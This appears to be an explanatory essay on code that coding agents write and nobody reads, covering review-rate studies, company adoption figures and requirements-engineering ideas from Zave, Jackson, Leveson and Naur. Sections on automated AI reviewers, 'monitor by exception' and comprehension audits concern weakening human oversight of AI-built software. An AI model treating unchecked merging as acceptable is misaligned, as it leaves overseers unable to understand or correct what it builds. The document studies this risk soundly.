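# Human understanding of software that is generated and not read

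## How code comes to be generated and not read

Unread code is code in use that no person has examined closely enough to explain. Until recently, most programs had at least one reader, because somebody had to write them. People can now request a program, or a change to one, from a coding agent and use the result without reading any of it. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes code from a request in ordinary language. A well-known example is Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025.

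Engineers disagree about how much it matters if people don't read generated code. To map the debate, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 web articles and forum threads for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Some writers warn that developers will stop building the understanding they used to get from reading each other's code. Others see no need for human readers and would leave the checking to AI systems. The disagreement is partly about what would be lost. Knowing how a program works is different from knowing what it is for, meaning the effect people want it to have in the world, and a person can have either kind of knowledge without the other.

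### Programs, tests and reviews

Source code is the text of a program, written in a language precise enough for a computer to follow. Large programs run to millions of lines. Programmers keep a shared copy, called the codebase, often on a hosting service such as GitHub, and change it a little at a time for years.

A programmer who wants to change the codebase opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can check before anyone merges it into the shared copy. The pull request shows the lines to be added and removed, along with a description and a comment thread. Computers then run the tests, which are small programs that try part of the code on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. For example, a test might check that a shopping cart holding two £5 items totals £10. In code review, a colleague reads the change, asks questions, requests corrections and eventually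 approves it. Review catches mistakes and spreads knowledge of the code through the team.

In practice, code review was often cursory even before agents. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, cite earlier research on ordinary human teams, where reviews tended to be brief discussions among few people that ended in quick approval. Anyone who complains that nobody reads agents' code properly has to take into account how people read code before.

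### One change, from request to merge

Suppose a clinic wants fewer missed appointments. A manager asks a coding agent with access to the clinic's booking program to text every patient a reminder the day before their appointment.

The agent begins with a plan. It searches the codebase for where the program stores appointments, finds that the clinic already pays for a text-message service, and outlines a job that runs each morning, picks out the next day's appointments and sends the messages. Some agents show the plan and wait for approval. Others continue without asking if their user has set them up that way. Previously, a programmer would sit down with the manager at this stage and ask exactly what the clinic wanted.

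The plan, like the request, leaves a lot open. What should happen when a parent has booked in three children under one phone number? What if the message service is down at nine in the morning? May the text name the department, on a phone that somebody else might pick up? Code cannot stay vague on such points, since the computer will do something in each case, and so the agent settles them as it writes. Here is one line of the finished code:

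```
if appointment.status == "confirmed": send_reminder(appointment)
```

Suppose a clinic uses generated code with a harmless-looking line that texts only patients whose appointments are marked "confirmed". If the booking program changes the status to "rescheduled" when a patient moves an appointment, those patients get no text, and they may well be the ones who most need it. Nobody at the clinic chose this, and no note records that there was a choice. A human programmer could have made the same mistake, but would have had some chance of stopping to ask while typing the line, and would have remembered it afterwards.

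The agent then writes several tests, which check that a confirmed appointment tomorrow produces one text and that a cancelled appointment or one next week produces none. All the tests pass, but none covers a moved appointment, because the agent based both the code and the tests on the same reading of the request. When a person writes the tests, they have to say what should happen in each case, which gives them another chance to notice that appointments can be moved.

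The agent opens a pull request with a tidy description. An automated reviewer, which is another AI model or a second copy of the same one, flags that the code ignores failed messages. The agent adds a retry, the reviewer raises nothing more, and the tests pass again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a step of this kind already in use at the company, where an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Such a reviewer may well catch the missing retry, but it has much less to go on about how this clinic's receptionists handle moved appointments, which a colleague who had once worked on the front desk might have asked about.

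The last step is the merge. Someone presses a button, or a rule merges the change as soon as every check has passed. If the manager looks at anything, it is probably the description and a row of green check marks. Under the older routine, the author and a reviewer had normally both read the code by this point. Here, possibly no one has, although a careful user can stop the agent at any step and read everything. The manager knows exactly what the reminders are for but is unaware that some patients never get one.

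### How much of the new code AI writes

The companies that build coding agents also use them heavily, and they report a fast-rising share of code written by agents. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company counts lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its attribution has gaps and other tools automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

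A later figure appears in a short news item, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. The item cites Anthropic's amended S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It carries a notice that an AI generated it from third-party data, so its details call for some caution.

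*Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75%. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a figure of 80% for OpenAI, from a 2026 interview with its co-founder Greg Brockman.

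These shares are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's May figure is a share of lines in production, its September figure is a share of "contributions", and Google's is a share of "new code". All three companies sell AI coding tools and have an interest in reporting large numbers. Google adds that its engineers approve the code, but an engineer can approve a change after only a glance.

For anyone who has to read the code, its volume matters more than the share that is generated. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that line counts almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but they don't overstate how much there is to read. If an engineer spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' changes in 2024, and those colleagues now produce eight times as much, reviewing with the same care would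 take eight hours a day. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

金融界, again citing the filing, puts the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 daily average. A jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is so steep that the two figures may well have been calculated differently. At either multiple, nobody could review everything at the old pace.

Outside these companies the visible share is much lower. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public repositories (stores of a project's code and its history) from 224 organisations doing prominent AI work. They looked for marks that agents tend to leave on pull requests, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or an agent's account. The share of pull requests with such a mark rose from zero in the first quarter of 2024 to 17% in the second quarter of 2026.

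That 17% is a minimum, because some tools leave no mark by default and one common way of merging erases the marks that others leave. But organisations that develop AI are probably quicker than most to adopt it, so the percentage is a poor guide to the share at a bank or a hospital. Activity on GitHub is a cruder indicator for the industry as a whole. According to Anthropic, programmers and agents recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) there in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026.

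### How often people review what agents submit

GitHub keeps a public record of who commented on each pull request, so researchers can count reviews. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars (a star is a user's bookmark, and a rough sign of popularity). They found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the pull requests that were reviewed, agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. A person therefore took part in a recorded review of about one in six of all the pull requests.

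Some of those traces are weak evidence of human review. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check. The comments that Duma and colleagues classified as human review range from detailed criticism of a design to "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

Someone may have read the code even if the record shows no review. A maintainer (one of the people who run a project) can read a whole change and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues had to count such cases as unreviewed because they could not distinguish them from changes that nobody had read. The person who gave the agent its task may also have read the result on their own screen before the pull request existed, or discussed it with a colleague in a chat outside GitHub. The sample also included changes that were never merged, so some of the unreviewed code never went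 into use.

The 61% also looks different when compared with how people treat each other's work. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 pull requests from agents with 5,574 from people in the same projects. They found no recorded review for 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's. Human participation was visible in about 30% of each group, but the mix of reviewers differed. Among reviewed pull requests, people worked without any AI reviewer on 25% of the human ones and only 8% of the agents'.

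Subtracting these shared projects from the full sample leaves about 24,000 agent pull requests, of which roughly 74% had no review. These pull requests account for the high overall figure, but the study has no human baseline for the projects they come from. Many of those projects may have a single active developer, with nobody else to review changes. The comparison also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

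Whether other people respond to a change made with an agent depends a good deal on whose account opens the pull request. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) extended the same dataset and separated pull requests opened by an agent's own account from those a person opened with an agent's help. Only 1.3% of the pull requests opened by an agent's account closed without a comment or review from any contributor. Among merged changes that people opened with an agent's help, 79% had no response from anyone else except AI bots, compared with 20% for changes that people made alone.

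A likely explanation is that projects treat whoever ran the agent as the author and trust that person to have looked at the code, though the record cannot show whether they did. This trust extends to strangers. People who had written none of the project's existing code got their agent-assisted changes merged in about four hours on average, compared with almost four days for newcomers who worked without AI. Gao and colleagues suspect that newcomers use agents mostly for small, easy jobs, but did not test this.

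The date of the data also matters, because both studies build on a collection that first appeared in 2025, when agents' pull requests were new. Agarwal and colleagues gathered the full histories of a different set of projects. Among merged agent pull requests, the share without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the steady rate for human pull requests. They take this to mean that developers merged agents' work unchecked at first and later came to review it much as they review each other's.

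They are wary of relying on it, though. They also cite contrary work by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Their own data also allow opposite conclusions. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. Either choice is reasonable, and it is debatable which one describes the manager in the clinic's case.

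Bodkin and colleagues offer the fullest count for projects close to AI research, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests in each quarter they studied. A person other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, much the same as in early 2024. The monthly review rate for changes with detected AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

That gap depends on the method of averaging. The pooled figures count each pull request once, so a few very busy projects dominate. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each project by its number of core contributors, the gap disappeared, and in June 2026 both rates were 78%. The shortfall is therefore concentrated in projects with many AI-assisted changes per contributor. In the projects where most contributors work, reviewers look at AI-assisted changes about as often as other changes.

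Reviews were much rarer for what the study calls fleet operators, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 5% to 15%. Part of the fall in reviews comes from new projects entering the sample. In projects active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues picked out the accounts by volume alone, so they did not check whether AI had written the changes.

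When people did review changes, they left fewer comments per line. In early 2024 reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 they left 1.8 on changes without detected AI use and 1.4 on changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers pay less attention, which may be right, but their monthly totals suggest that much of the decline comes from the larger size of the changes. In January 2024 the average reviewed change had about 350 lines and received 1.4 comments. In June 2026 reviewed changes averaged about 600 lines without detected AI use and about 770 with it, and both kinds received an average of 1.1 comments. The line counts also include files that other tools generate, which few people would comment on.

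### What people at the laboratories still read

All of these counts come from open-source projects, whose records are public. The leading laboratories keep their codebases closed, and Bodkin and colleagues found none that publishes figures on how well its staff understand what agents produce. The evidence from these laboratories is limited to what the companies and their employees choose to say.

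Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scheme called *Steps of AI Adoption* in July 2026 and wrote that Anthropic was on step 3 and "pushing toward 4". At step 3, as Bodkin and colleagues describe it, development runs automatically and people manage by exception, which means they step in only when something signals a problem. The safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents. At step 4, which Cherny calls "AI-native", Claude itself starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them, while "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". Neither step includes a check that any person understands the code. In the clinic, the manager at step 3 would hear about the reminders again only if a check failed. At step 4, an agent might have noticed the missed appointments and started work before anybody asked.

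Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to the company's September figure (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the output.

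Some researchers say they have largely stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote in a 2026 personal statement on AI risk, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and described colleagues who were losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models drive. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that there was no real choice but to have a second copy of Astra, the company's model, read what the first had produced. According to roon, "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code", meaning generations of models, so the change was only months old. Anthropic quotes one employee who had written no code for about five months and another who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

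These are only a few remarks, and the people who quoted them chose them for a purpose. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researchers to support their proposal for comprehension audits, in which outside examiners would test whether staff can explain what they have built. Anthropic picked its quotations for an essay on how fast AI development is speeding up. It is also unclear what the speakers read instead of the code. A researcher who no longer opens the code may still study the results of every experiment, or may read only an agent's summary of them.

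## What a system is for, what it should do and how it does it

An engineer who has read every line of a program can explain its mechanism, which is how the code produces the program's behaviour. A researcher who studies only the results may better understand the program's purpose. People tend to confuse several things that lie between mechanism and purpose: what should become true in the world, what the program should do, and what else must be true for the program's behaviour to bring about that result. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve, has a fairly exact way of distinguishing them.

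### The world and the machine

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed this way of thinking in the 1990s and set it out most fully in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave says its main lesson is that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements. The environment is the part of the world that the system will interact with and affect.

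A requirement states what should be true in the world once the system is in use, and it need not mention a computer. A specification states how the system must behave at its boundary with the world, but not how it works inside. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that takes its definitions from the 1997 paper, adds that programmers should be able to implement a specification directly. A domain assumption is a fact about the world that must hold for a correct specification to meet the requirement.

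Domain assumptions state what people take to be facts, while requirements and specifications express wishes. In *Software Requirements & Specifications*, Jackson compares this distinction to the grammatical difference between "You sing" and "May you sing!"

Jackson (1997) uses a lift as the main example in *The meaning of requirements* to explain how the pieces fit together. The customer wants the lift to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. The program can only set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read sensors in the shaft. A suitable specification is to run the motor upwards until the sensor for that floor comes on, and then switch the motor off.

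Whether the lift reaches the floor depends on the equipment. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when the lift is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the lift rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it ends up a quarter of an inch short. If worn brakes let it coast for 12 inches, it would stop almost 4 inches too high, but the program would still meet its specification.

In 2000 Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave published a condensed version, *A reference model for requirements and specifications*, which uses five letters. R is the requirement and S the specification. W, for world, covers the domain assumptions. P is the program, and M is the machine it runs on, including any software underneath it such as the operating system. Two claims have to hold:

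```
W, S ⊢ R
P, M ⊢ S
```

The sign ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. The claim about the world is that if the domain assumptions (W) are true, any system that meets the specification (S) will bring about the requirement (R). The claim about the program is that it meets the specification when it runs on this machine. If both claims hold, running the program in that world meets the requirement. Jackson insists that R must follow from W and S "with no further knowledge of the environment", so W has to include every fact about the environment the argument depends on.

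The two claims share only S, so different people can check them. People who understand lifts can check the claim about the world without reading code, and programmers can check the claim about the program without understanding lifts. Software engineers have therefore long accepted that a programmer may not know what a program is for, as long as someone else does.

In the text-reminder example, the clinic manager wanted fewer missed appointments, which is a requirement, and asked for a text to every patient the day before, which is close to a specification. Nobody wrote down the assumption connecting the two, that patients miss appointments because they forget.

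### An invented example: refills at a pharmacy

Suppose a pharmacy program refuses a refill until 25 days have passed since the patient's last pack. The requirement is that no patient accumulates more than 100 surplus tablets a year. Packs hold 30 tablets, and patients take one a day.

A patient who collects as early as the program allows gets a pack at the start of the year and another every 25 days, the last on day 350. That makes 15 packs in 365 days, or 450 tablets. The patient takes 365 of them and has 85 left, which is within the limit.

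The 25-day gap between packs comes from working backwards from the pharmacy's requirement. *Requirement Progression in Problem Frames Applied to a Proton Therapy System*, by Seater and Daniel Jackson, describes a technique for moving a requirement step by step towards the machine, leaving a trail of domain assumptions called "breadcrumbs". The pharmacy's requirement is about tablets in people's homes, which the program cannot detect. If patients take one tablet a day, a surplus of at most 100 means that they obtain at most 465 tablets a year. If they have no other source, this pharmacy may give each of them at most 465. If a pack holds 30 tablets, that is 15 packs. The shortest gap in whole days that limits a patient to 15 packs a year is 25 days. With a gap of 24 days, the patient could collect a sixteenth pack on day 360 and finish the year with a surplus of 115. Each "if" is a domain assumption,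 and the program can control only the gap between packs.

Suppose the supplier replaces the 30-tablet packs with packs of 90. The program still releases up to 15 packs a year, but they now hold 1,350 tablets, a surplus of 985. The code is unchanged and still refuses a refill on day 24 and releases a pack on day 25, so every test of the 25-day rule passes. To restore the limit, the pharmacy would have to lengthen the gap to 73 days, which allows five packs a year and again leaves a surplus of 85 tablets.

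Someone who reads the code finds a line that compares a number of days with 25. They can state the rule exactly from that line, but the program doesn't contain the limit of 100 tablets or the pack size of 30. After a careful reading, they could reasonably report that the program works.

People can know some of the five letters and not others, and what they are likely to miss depends on the gap:

| Letter | In the pharmacy | What people miss if nobody knows it |
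|---|---|---|
| R, requirement | No patient gathers more than 100 surplus tablets a year | They can't tell whether the program does any good |
| W, domain assumptions | Packs hold 30 tablets; patients take one a day and have no other source | They don't notice when a change in the world defeats the rule |
| S, specification | Refuse a refill until 25 days after the last pack | They can't tell a fault from intended behaviour |
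| P, program | The code that looks up the last pack and counts the days | They can't trace a fault or foresee the side effects of a change |
| M, machine | The computer, its clock and its database | They don't expect a new database or a wrong clock to change the day count |

People who don't read the code don't know P. The pharmacist who set the policy probably never knew P, but does know R and could work out the effect of the larger packs in a minute if somebody mentioned them. A contractor who translates the program into a newer language might master P, M and S, and would faithfully reproduce the 25-day rule, even for 90-tablet packs.

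Domain assumptions are especially easy to overlook because the program runs whether or not anyone has written them down. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car that releases its own handbrake. The designers want the brake to release when the driver wants to start moving, and they treat a rise in the motor's speed as the sign of this. But the motor also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so turning on the air conditioner in a parked car would release the brake. The designers therefore have to consider the air conditioner, even though it seems unrelated to the brake.

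Van Lamsweerde also separates assumptions about how people will behave from assumptions about the rest of the world. The pharmacy can encourage patients to take a tablet every day, for example with a printed leaflet, but it cannot influence the size of the supplier's packs and can only watch for a change.

Even the words of a requirement can be ambiguous. Jackson describes an airline system whose designers assume everyone knows what a flight is, until somebody asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. The pharmacy would have to decide what "surplus" means for a patient whose doctor stops the treatment halfway through a pack. If nobody decides, the program will still handle such a patient in some particular way.

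### Why code leaves the purpose open

A reader can't deduce the requirement from the code. Given the original packs, the 25-day rule guarantees that no patient gathers more than 100 surplus tablets a year, but it also guarantees that no patient gathers more than 90 and that nobody collects tablets more than 15 times a year. All three guarantees follow from W and S, and the logic doesn't show which one people wanted.

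Two pharmacies could run the same program for different reasons. One wants to prevent stockpiling. The other has an insurer that pays for at most one pack every 25 days, and it doesn't want to hand out packs it can't bill for. The code, the tests and the answer to every request are the same at both pharmacies.

The difference matters when something has to change. If the packs grow to 90 tablets, the pharmacy worried about stockpiles has to lengthen the gap between refills, while the one worried about billing should leave it alone until the insurer changes its terms. If a patient offers to pay cash for an early refill before a long trip, the insurer's limit is no reason to refuse, but the risk of a stockpile may be. If the insurer drops its limit, the pharmacy worried about billing should delete the rule, but deleting it at the other pharmacy would remove a safeguard. A programmer or coding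 agent told only to "update the program for the new packs" cannot work out the right change from the code, even by reading it carefully.

A written requirement may also fail to make its purpose clear. A limit of 100 surplus tablets might exist to prevent overdoses or to reduce waste. For some drugs, 100 is far too many to prevent an overdose, while a limit meant to reduce waste should probably depend on the price. People who know only the number can't tell what the limit is for, just as someone who reads only the code can't tell what the system should do.

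Real code contains more than behaviour. A programmer might name the rule `prevent_stockpiling` or add a comment with the insurer's contract number, and the pull request that introduced the rule may include a discussion of the reasons. An experienced pharmacist could also make a good guess on seeing a 25-day gap. The claim about code is therefore only that its behaviour fits more than one purpose, and that the evidence that narrows the choice comes from somewhere other than the behaviour.

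Names and comments are useful when they preserve rationale, the reason somebody built a thing one way and not another. Programmers have usually kept much of the rationale in their heads, as part of what the computer scientist Peter Naur called the theory of a program. When an agent writes the code from a request that doesn't include a reason, a name such as `prevent_stockpiling` is only the agent's guess at one.

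### Recording the reason at every level

In 2000 Nancy Leveson, who works on system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the intent specification, a type of document that records a design together with the reasons for it. It describes a system at seven levels. Level 0 contains the management plans, and level 1 contains the system's purpose, including its goals, constraints, hazards and assumptions about the environment. The lower levels cover the design principles (2), the outward behaviour of each part (3), the detailed design of the parts (4), the code and hardware (5), and the records of the system in operation (6). Each level contains the reasons for the one below it, and links let an engineer trace a decision up to its goal or down to the code.

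*Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, applies the method to TCAS II, an airliner device that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. One requirement is that it protect aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. The entry beneath records the assumption that a commercial aircraft flies at up to 600 knots and climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so two can approach each other at twice those rates. If faster aircraft come into service, an engineer can see which numbers to revisit. Leveson warns that without such a record, numbers tend to become "gospel" and everyone is afraid to change them.

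Another TCAS requirement covers traffic of up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. It was based on a recorded assumption that traffic might become that dense by 1990 and would get no denser over the next 20 years. The assumption therefore covered traffic only until around 2010, which nobody could have worked out from the code.

Leveson separates goals from constraints. Avoiding interference with air traffic control on the ground is a constraint on TCAS rather than its goal, since the surest way to achieve it would be not to build TCAS. Similarly, a pharmacy could prevent every surplus by never dispensing tablets. People's intent for a system includes its purpose, along with their constraints on how to achieve it and their reasons. Someone who knows only the purpose could do a lot of damage in pursuing it.

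*An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System* (Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson, 2001) presents part of an intent specification for Tessellator, a robot for waterproofing and inspecting the roughly 17,000 heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the Space Shuttle. After starting up or recovering from a temporary shutdown, the robot enters a mode in which a person steers it. The reason, given in the entry marked "Intent", is that only a person can judge whether the hangar is free of obstacles or whether the recovery has fully worked. Without that entry, the mode might look like an arbitrary default in the code. An engineer who wants to save time by returning to automatic control can learn from the entry what would have to be true first.

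A recorded reason can also show that something is safe to remove. Tessellator has to stop before its laser scanner takes a position reading, because the scanner's calculations assume the robot is standing still. A scanner that could correct for motion would make the stop unnecessary. Navarro and colleagues note that engineers who lack such explanations have sometimes left obsolete functions in place for fear of breaking something, and that this has led to accidents. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is the best-known case.

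The Tessellator document demonstrates the method but does not test it. It covers three of the seven levels, and Navarro and colleagues altered the robot's original software design to make it more interesting to study. Leveson says the format includes only what a detailed specification would normally contain, and that a text editor with hyperlinks is enough to write one. *IntentSpec*, a template from the internet company Akamai, suggests some interest outside aerospace. For the pharmacy, one sentence next to the number 25 would have been enough, as long as somebody read it when the packs changed.

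The neuroscientist David Marr made a related distinction in *Vision* (1982). He argued that a full explanation of an information-processing system has to cover what it computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure.

Marr's example was a cash register, which computes addition. Addition is the right operation because of how people think shopping should work. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, and paying for them in two piles should cost the same as paying in one. If a customer returns something for a full refund, the net cost should be zero. These conditions lead to addition whether the register uses decimal or binary digits, or gears or chips. Marr compared studying vision through neurons alone to studying the flight of birds through feathers alone.

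Marr put the "what" and the "why" on the same level, which works well for a cash register because the rules of shopping rarely change. The pharmacy example is a reason to separate them, as Zave and Jackson do, because the program kept meeting its specification after the reason for that specification no longer held. But Marr's approach does suggest where to look for a missing purpose. Nobody designed the eye, so Marr looked for the "why" in the world that an animal has to see. Jackson similarly advises looking for what a software system does in the domain where people use it.

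### Purpose as what a system does

Some people doubt that a system has any purpose apart from its behaviour. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves. He said that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer (2002) recommended this saying in *What is cybernetics?* as a better starting point than the good intentions people usually attribute to a system. Quality Digest quotes his advice that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". Beer saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do.

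The pharmacy example shows why this is attractive. Suppose that, five years after the packs changed, a relative complains that a patient has thousands of spare tablets at home. It would not help the relative much if the manager replied that the program's purpose is to prevent stockpiles. Official purposes can be out of date, and some were never sincere. Somebody who inherits an undocumented program would be sensible to start by finding out what it does.

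Hyrum's law, named after the Google software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a piece of software has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whatever the software's makers promised. Winters, Manshreck and Wright discuss a standard example, the hash table, in *Software Engineering at Google* (2020). Programmers often store items in this structure, which does not guarantee the order in which the items come back. If the order stays the same for long enough, some programs come to rely on it, and they break when a new version changes it.

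Something similar could happen at the pharmacy. Suppose the program keeps a list of refused requests, which a programmer added to help find errors. Local doctors start using the list to spot patients who run out early and may be taking too many tablets. No requirement mentions the list, but a programmer who deletes it as clutter removes something people now want.

Hyrum's law is therefore a good reason not to treat the original documents as a complete account of a system's purpose, but it does not make the code a better guide. The line of code that writes the list does not change when the doctors start using the list, so the only way to learn about that use is to ask the doctors or watch them.

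Beer's saying also gives less support to reading purpose from behaviour than it seems to. Beer's own examples include a car company that moved spare parts slowly between repair shops. The company might see this as a system for minimising the money tied up in stock, while a customer waiting for a repair saw a system for not supplying spare parts. Beer accepted that the observer attributes the purpose, and here two observers attribute different purposes to the same behaviour, much as with the two pharmacies that have the same code. The saying is therefore more useful as a warning about official aims than as a method for discovering the real ones.

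Taken literally, Beer's claim that a system's purpose is what it does would also mean that a system can never fail. If the purpose of the pharmacy program is whatever it does, then its purpose changed on the day the larger packs arrived, and there is nothing to repair. Beer's word "constantly" excludes occasional faults, but it leaves unclear how long a fault has to last before it becomes the purpose. Van Lamsweerde's distinction between descriptive statements, which cover what a program does, and prescriptive statements, which cover what people want from it, avoids this difficulty. People can negotiate, weaken or replace a prescription, and it can remain in force while the program falls short of it.

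In *Specification* (2011), the philosopher of computing Raymond Turner asked how a specification differs from a scientific theory, since either can describe the same object in the same terms. He distinguished them by what people correct when the description and the object disagree. If a planet is not where a theory predicts, astronomers revise the theory, whereas if a program does not do what its specification requires, programmers revise the program.

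The sentence "the program refuses refills before day 25" can be a description or a specification. If the program allows a refill on day 20, somebody should edit the sentence if it is a description, or fix the program if it is a specification. You can't tell which it is from the wording, because the difference is in how people use the sentence. Saul Kripke argued similarly in 1982 that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer meant it to compute, not only on its physical parts.

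Suppose the clinic's agent writes the reminder program and then a document explaining what the code does. An accurate document will describe the code with its faults. It might correctly state that the program sends texts for confirmed appointments, but it cannot show that leaving out rescheduled ones was a mistake, because it only describes what the program does. To make it a specification, someone who knows what the clinic wants has to read it, correct it and agree to hold the program to it.

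Even then, the specification is a standard only for the program, and it can be wrong for the requirement, as the 25-day rule was after the packs changed. Jackson warns that software can satisfy its specification and still produce disastrous results. A formal proof that the program meets its specification would not remove the problem, because the proof takes the specification as given, and Jackson considers any formal account of the everyday world "inevitably imperfect". The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the step from a real-world problem to a set of requirements "The Pleasantness Problem", according to the blogger egdaylight. At the pharmacy, the quickest way to check that step is to look at the size of the packs on the shelf.

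## Where the understanding of a program is kept

A pharmacy could keep the reason for its 25-day refill rule in a document, in a comment next to the code or in the pharmacist's memory. Software teams have mostly relied on memory. People who write a program learn far more about it than they write down, and their team loses that knowledge when they leave or forget, or when the program changes without them.

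### Naur and the two compiler teams

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that programmers' main product is their own knowledge of how the program deals with some part of the world. He called this knowledge a theory and considered the code and documents secondary. The paper's best-known evidence is a story about two teams and a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run.

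Group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same programming language, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Under their contract, group B received the annotated code, full documentation, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B then worked out how to add the new language features and sent its proposals to group A for review.

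In several major cases, group B did not use facilities already in the compiler's structure, although the documentation discussed them at length. Instead, it proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's "power and simplicity". The members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

Naur gives no technical details, but an invented example shows how a patch can work and still do damage. Suppose the compiler handles all arithmetic through one table, with a row for each operation giving its symbol and machine instruction. Someone who knows the design can add powers by adding a row, while someone who doesn't might write separate code to look for the power symbol wherever it can occur. Both versions give the right answers. But with the second, anyone who later improves how the compiler uses the table, perhaps to give clearer error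 messages, has to find the separate code and change that as well, and after twenty such patches the table saves hardly any work.

The real compiler eventually decayed. Other programmers in group B's organisation took it over without group A's guidance. About ten years later, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible but that all kinds of additions had made it ineffective.

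Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The manufacturer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for several years, beginning during its design. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly had problems that the manufacturer's programmers could easily clear up.

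Naur concluded that documents cannot convey the most important knowledge about a program. Both cases are anecdotes, from Naur's own experience or that of people he knew, and they also fit the milder conclusion that documents sometimes fail to convey it. Group B may have skimmed the documentation, or group A may have written it in a way that only made sense to people who already knew the design. Group B did get the compiler it wanted, so its case is at least good evidence that having someone experienced to ask helps.

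### What a programmer with the theory can do

Naur borrowed this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For example, a student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't have Newton's theory until they can see how it applies to pendulums and planets.

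According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do things that the documents alone don't make possible. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and where the program deals with any given thing. At the clinic with the text reminders, such a programmer would know what "confirmed" means at the front desk and what happens to a patient who moves an appointment. They can also explain why each part is the way it is.

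The third ability is to respond sensibly to a request for a change, by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Suppose the clinic wants to text patients when a doctor is ill. The text resembles a reminder, but it has to reach every patient with an appointment that day, confirmed or not. A programmer with the theory would notice this difference before reusing the reminder code.

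Naur's theory therefore covers both purpose and mechanism. Zave and Jackson's division of labour, between people who know the world and people who know the code, works while the specification stays the same. When the specification has to change, somebody must compare the new demand with the existing program. A pharmacist and a contractor who knows only the code could do that together, though neither could alone, and Naur does describe a team as having the theory.

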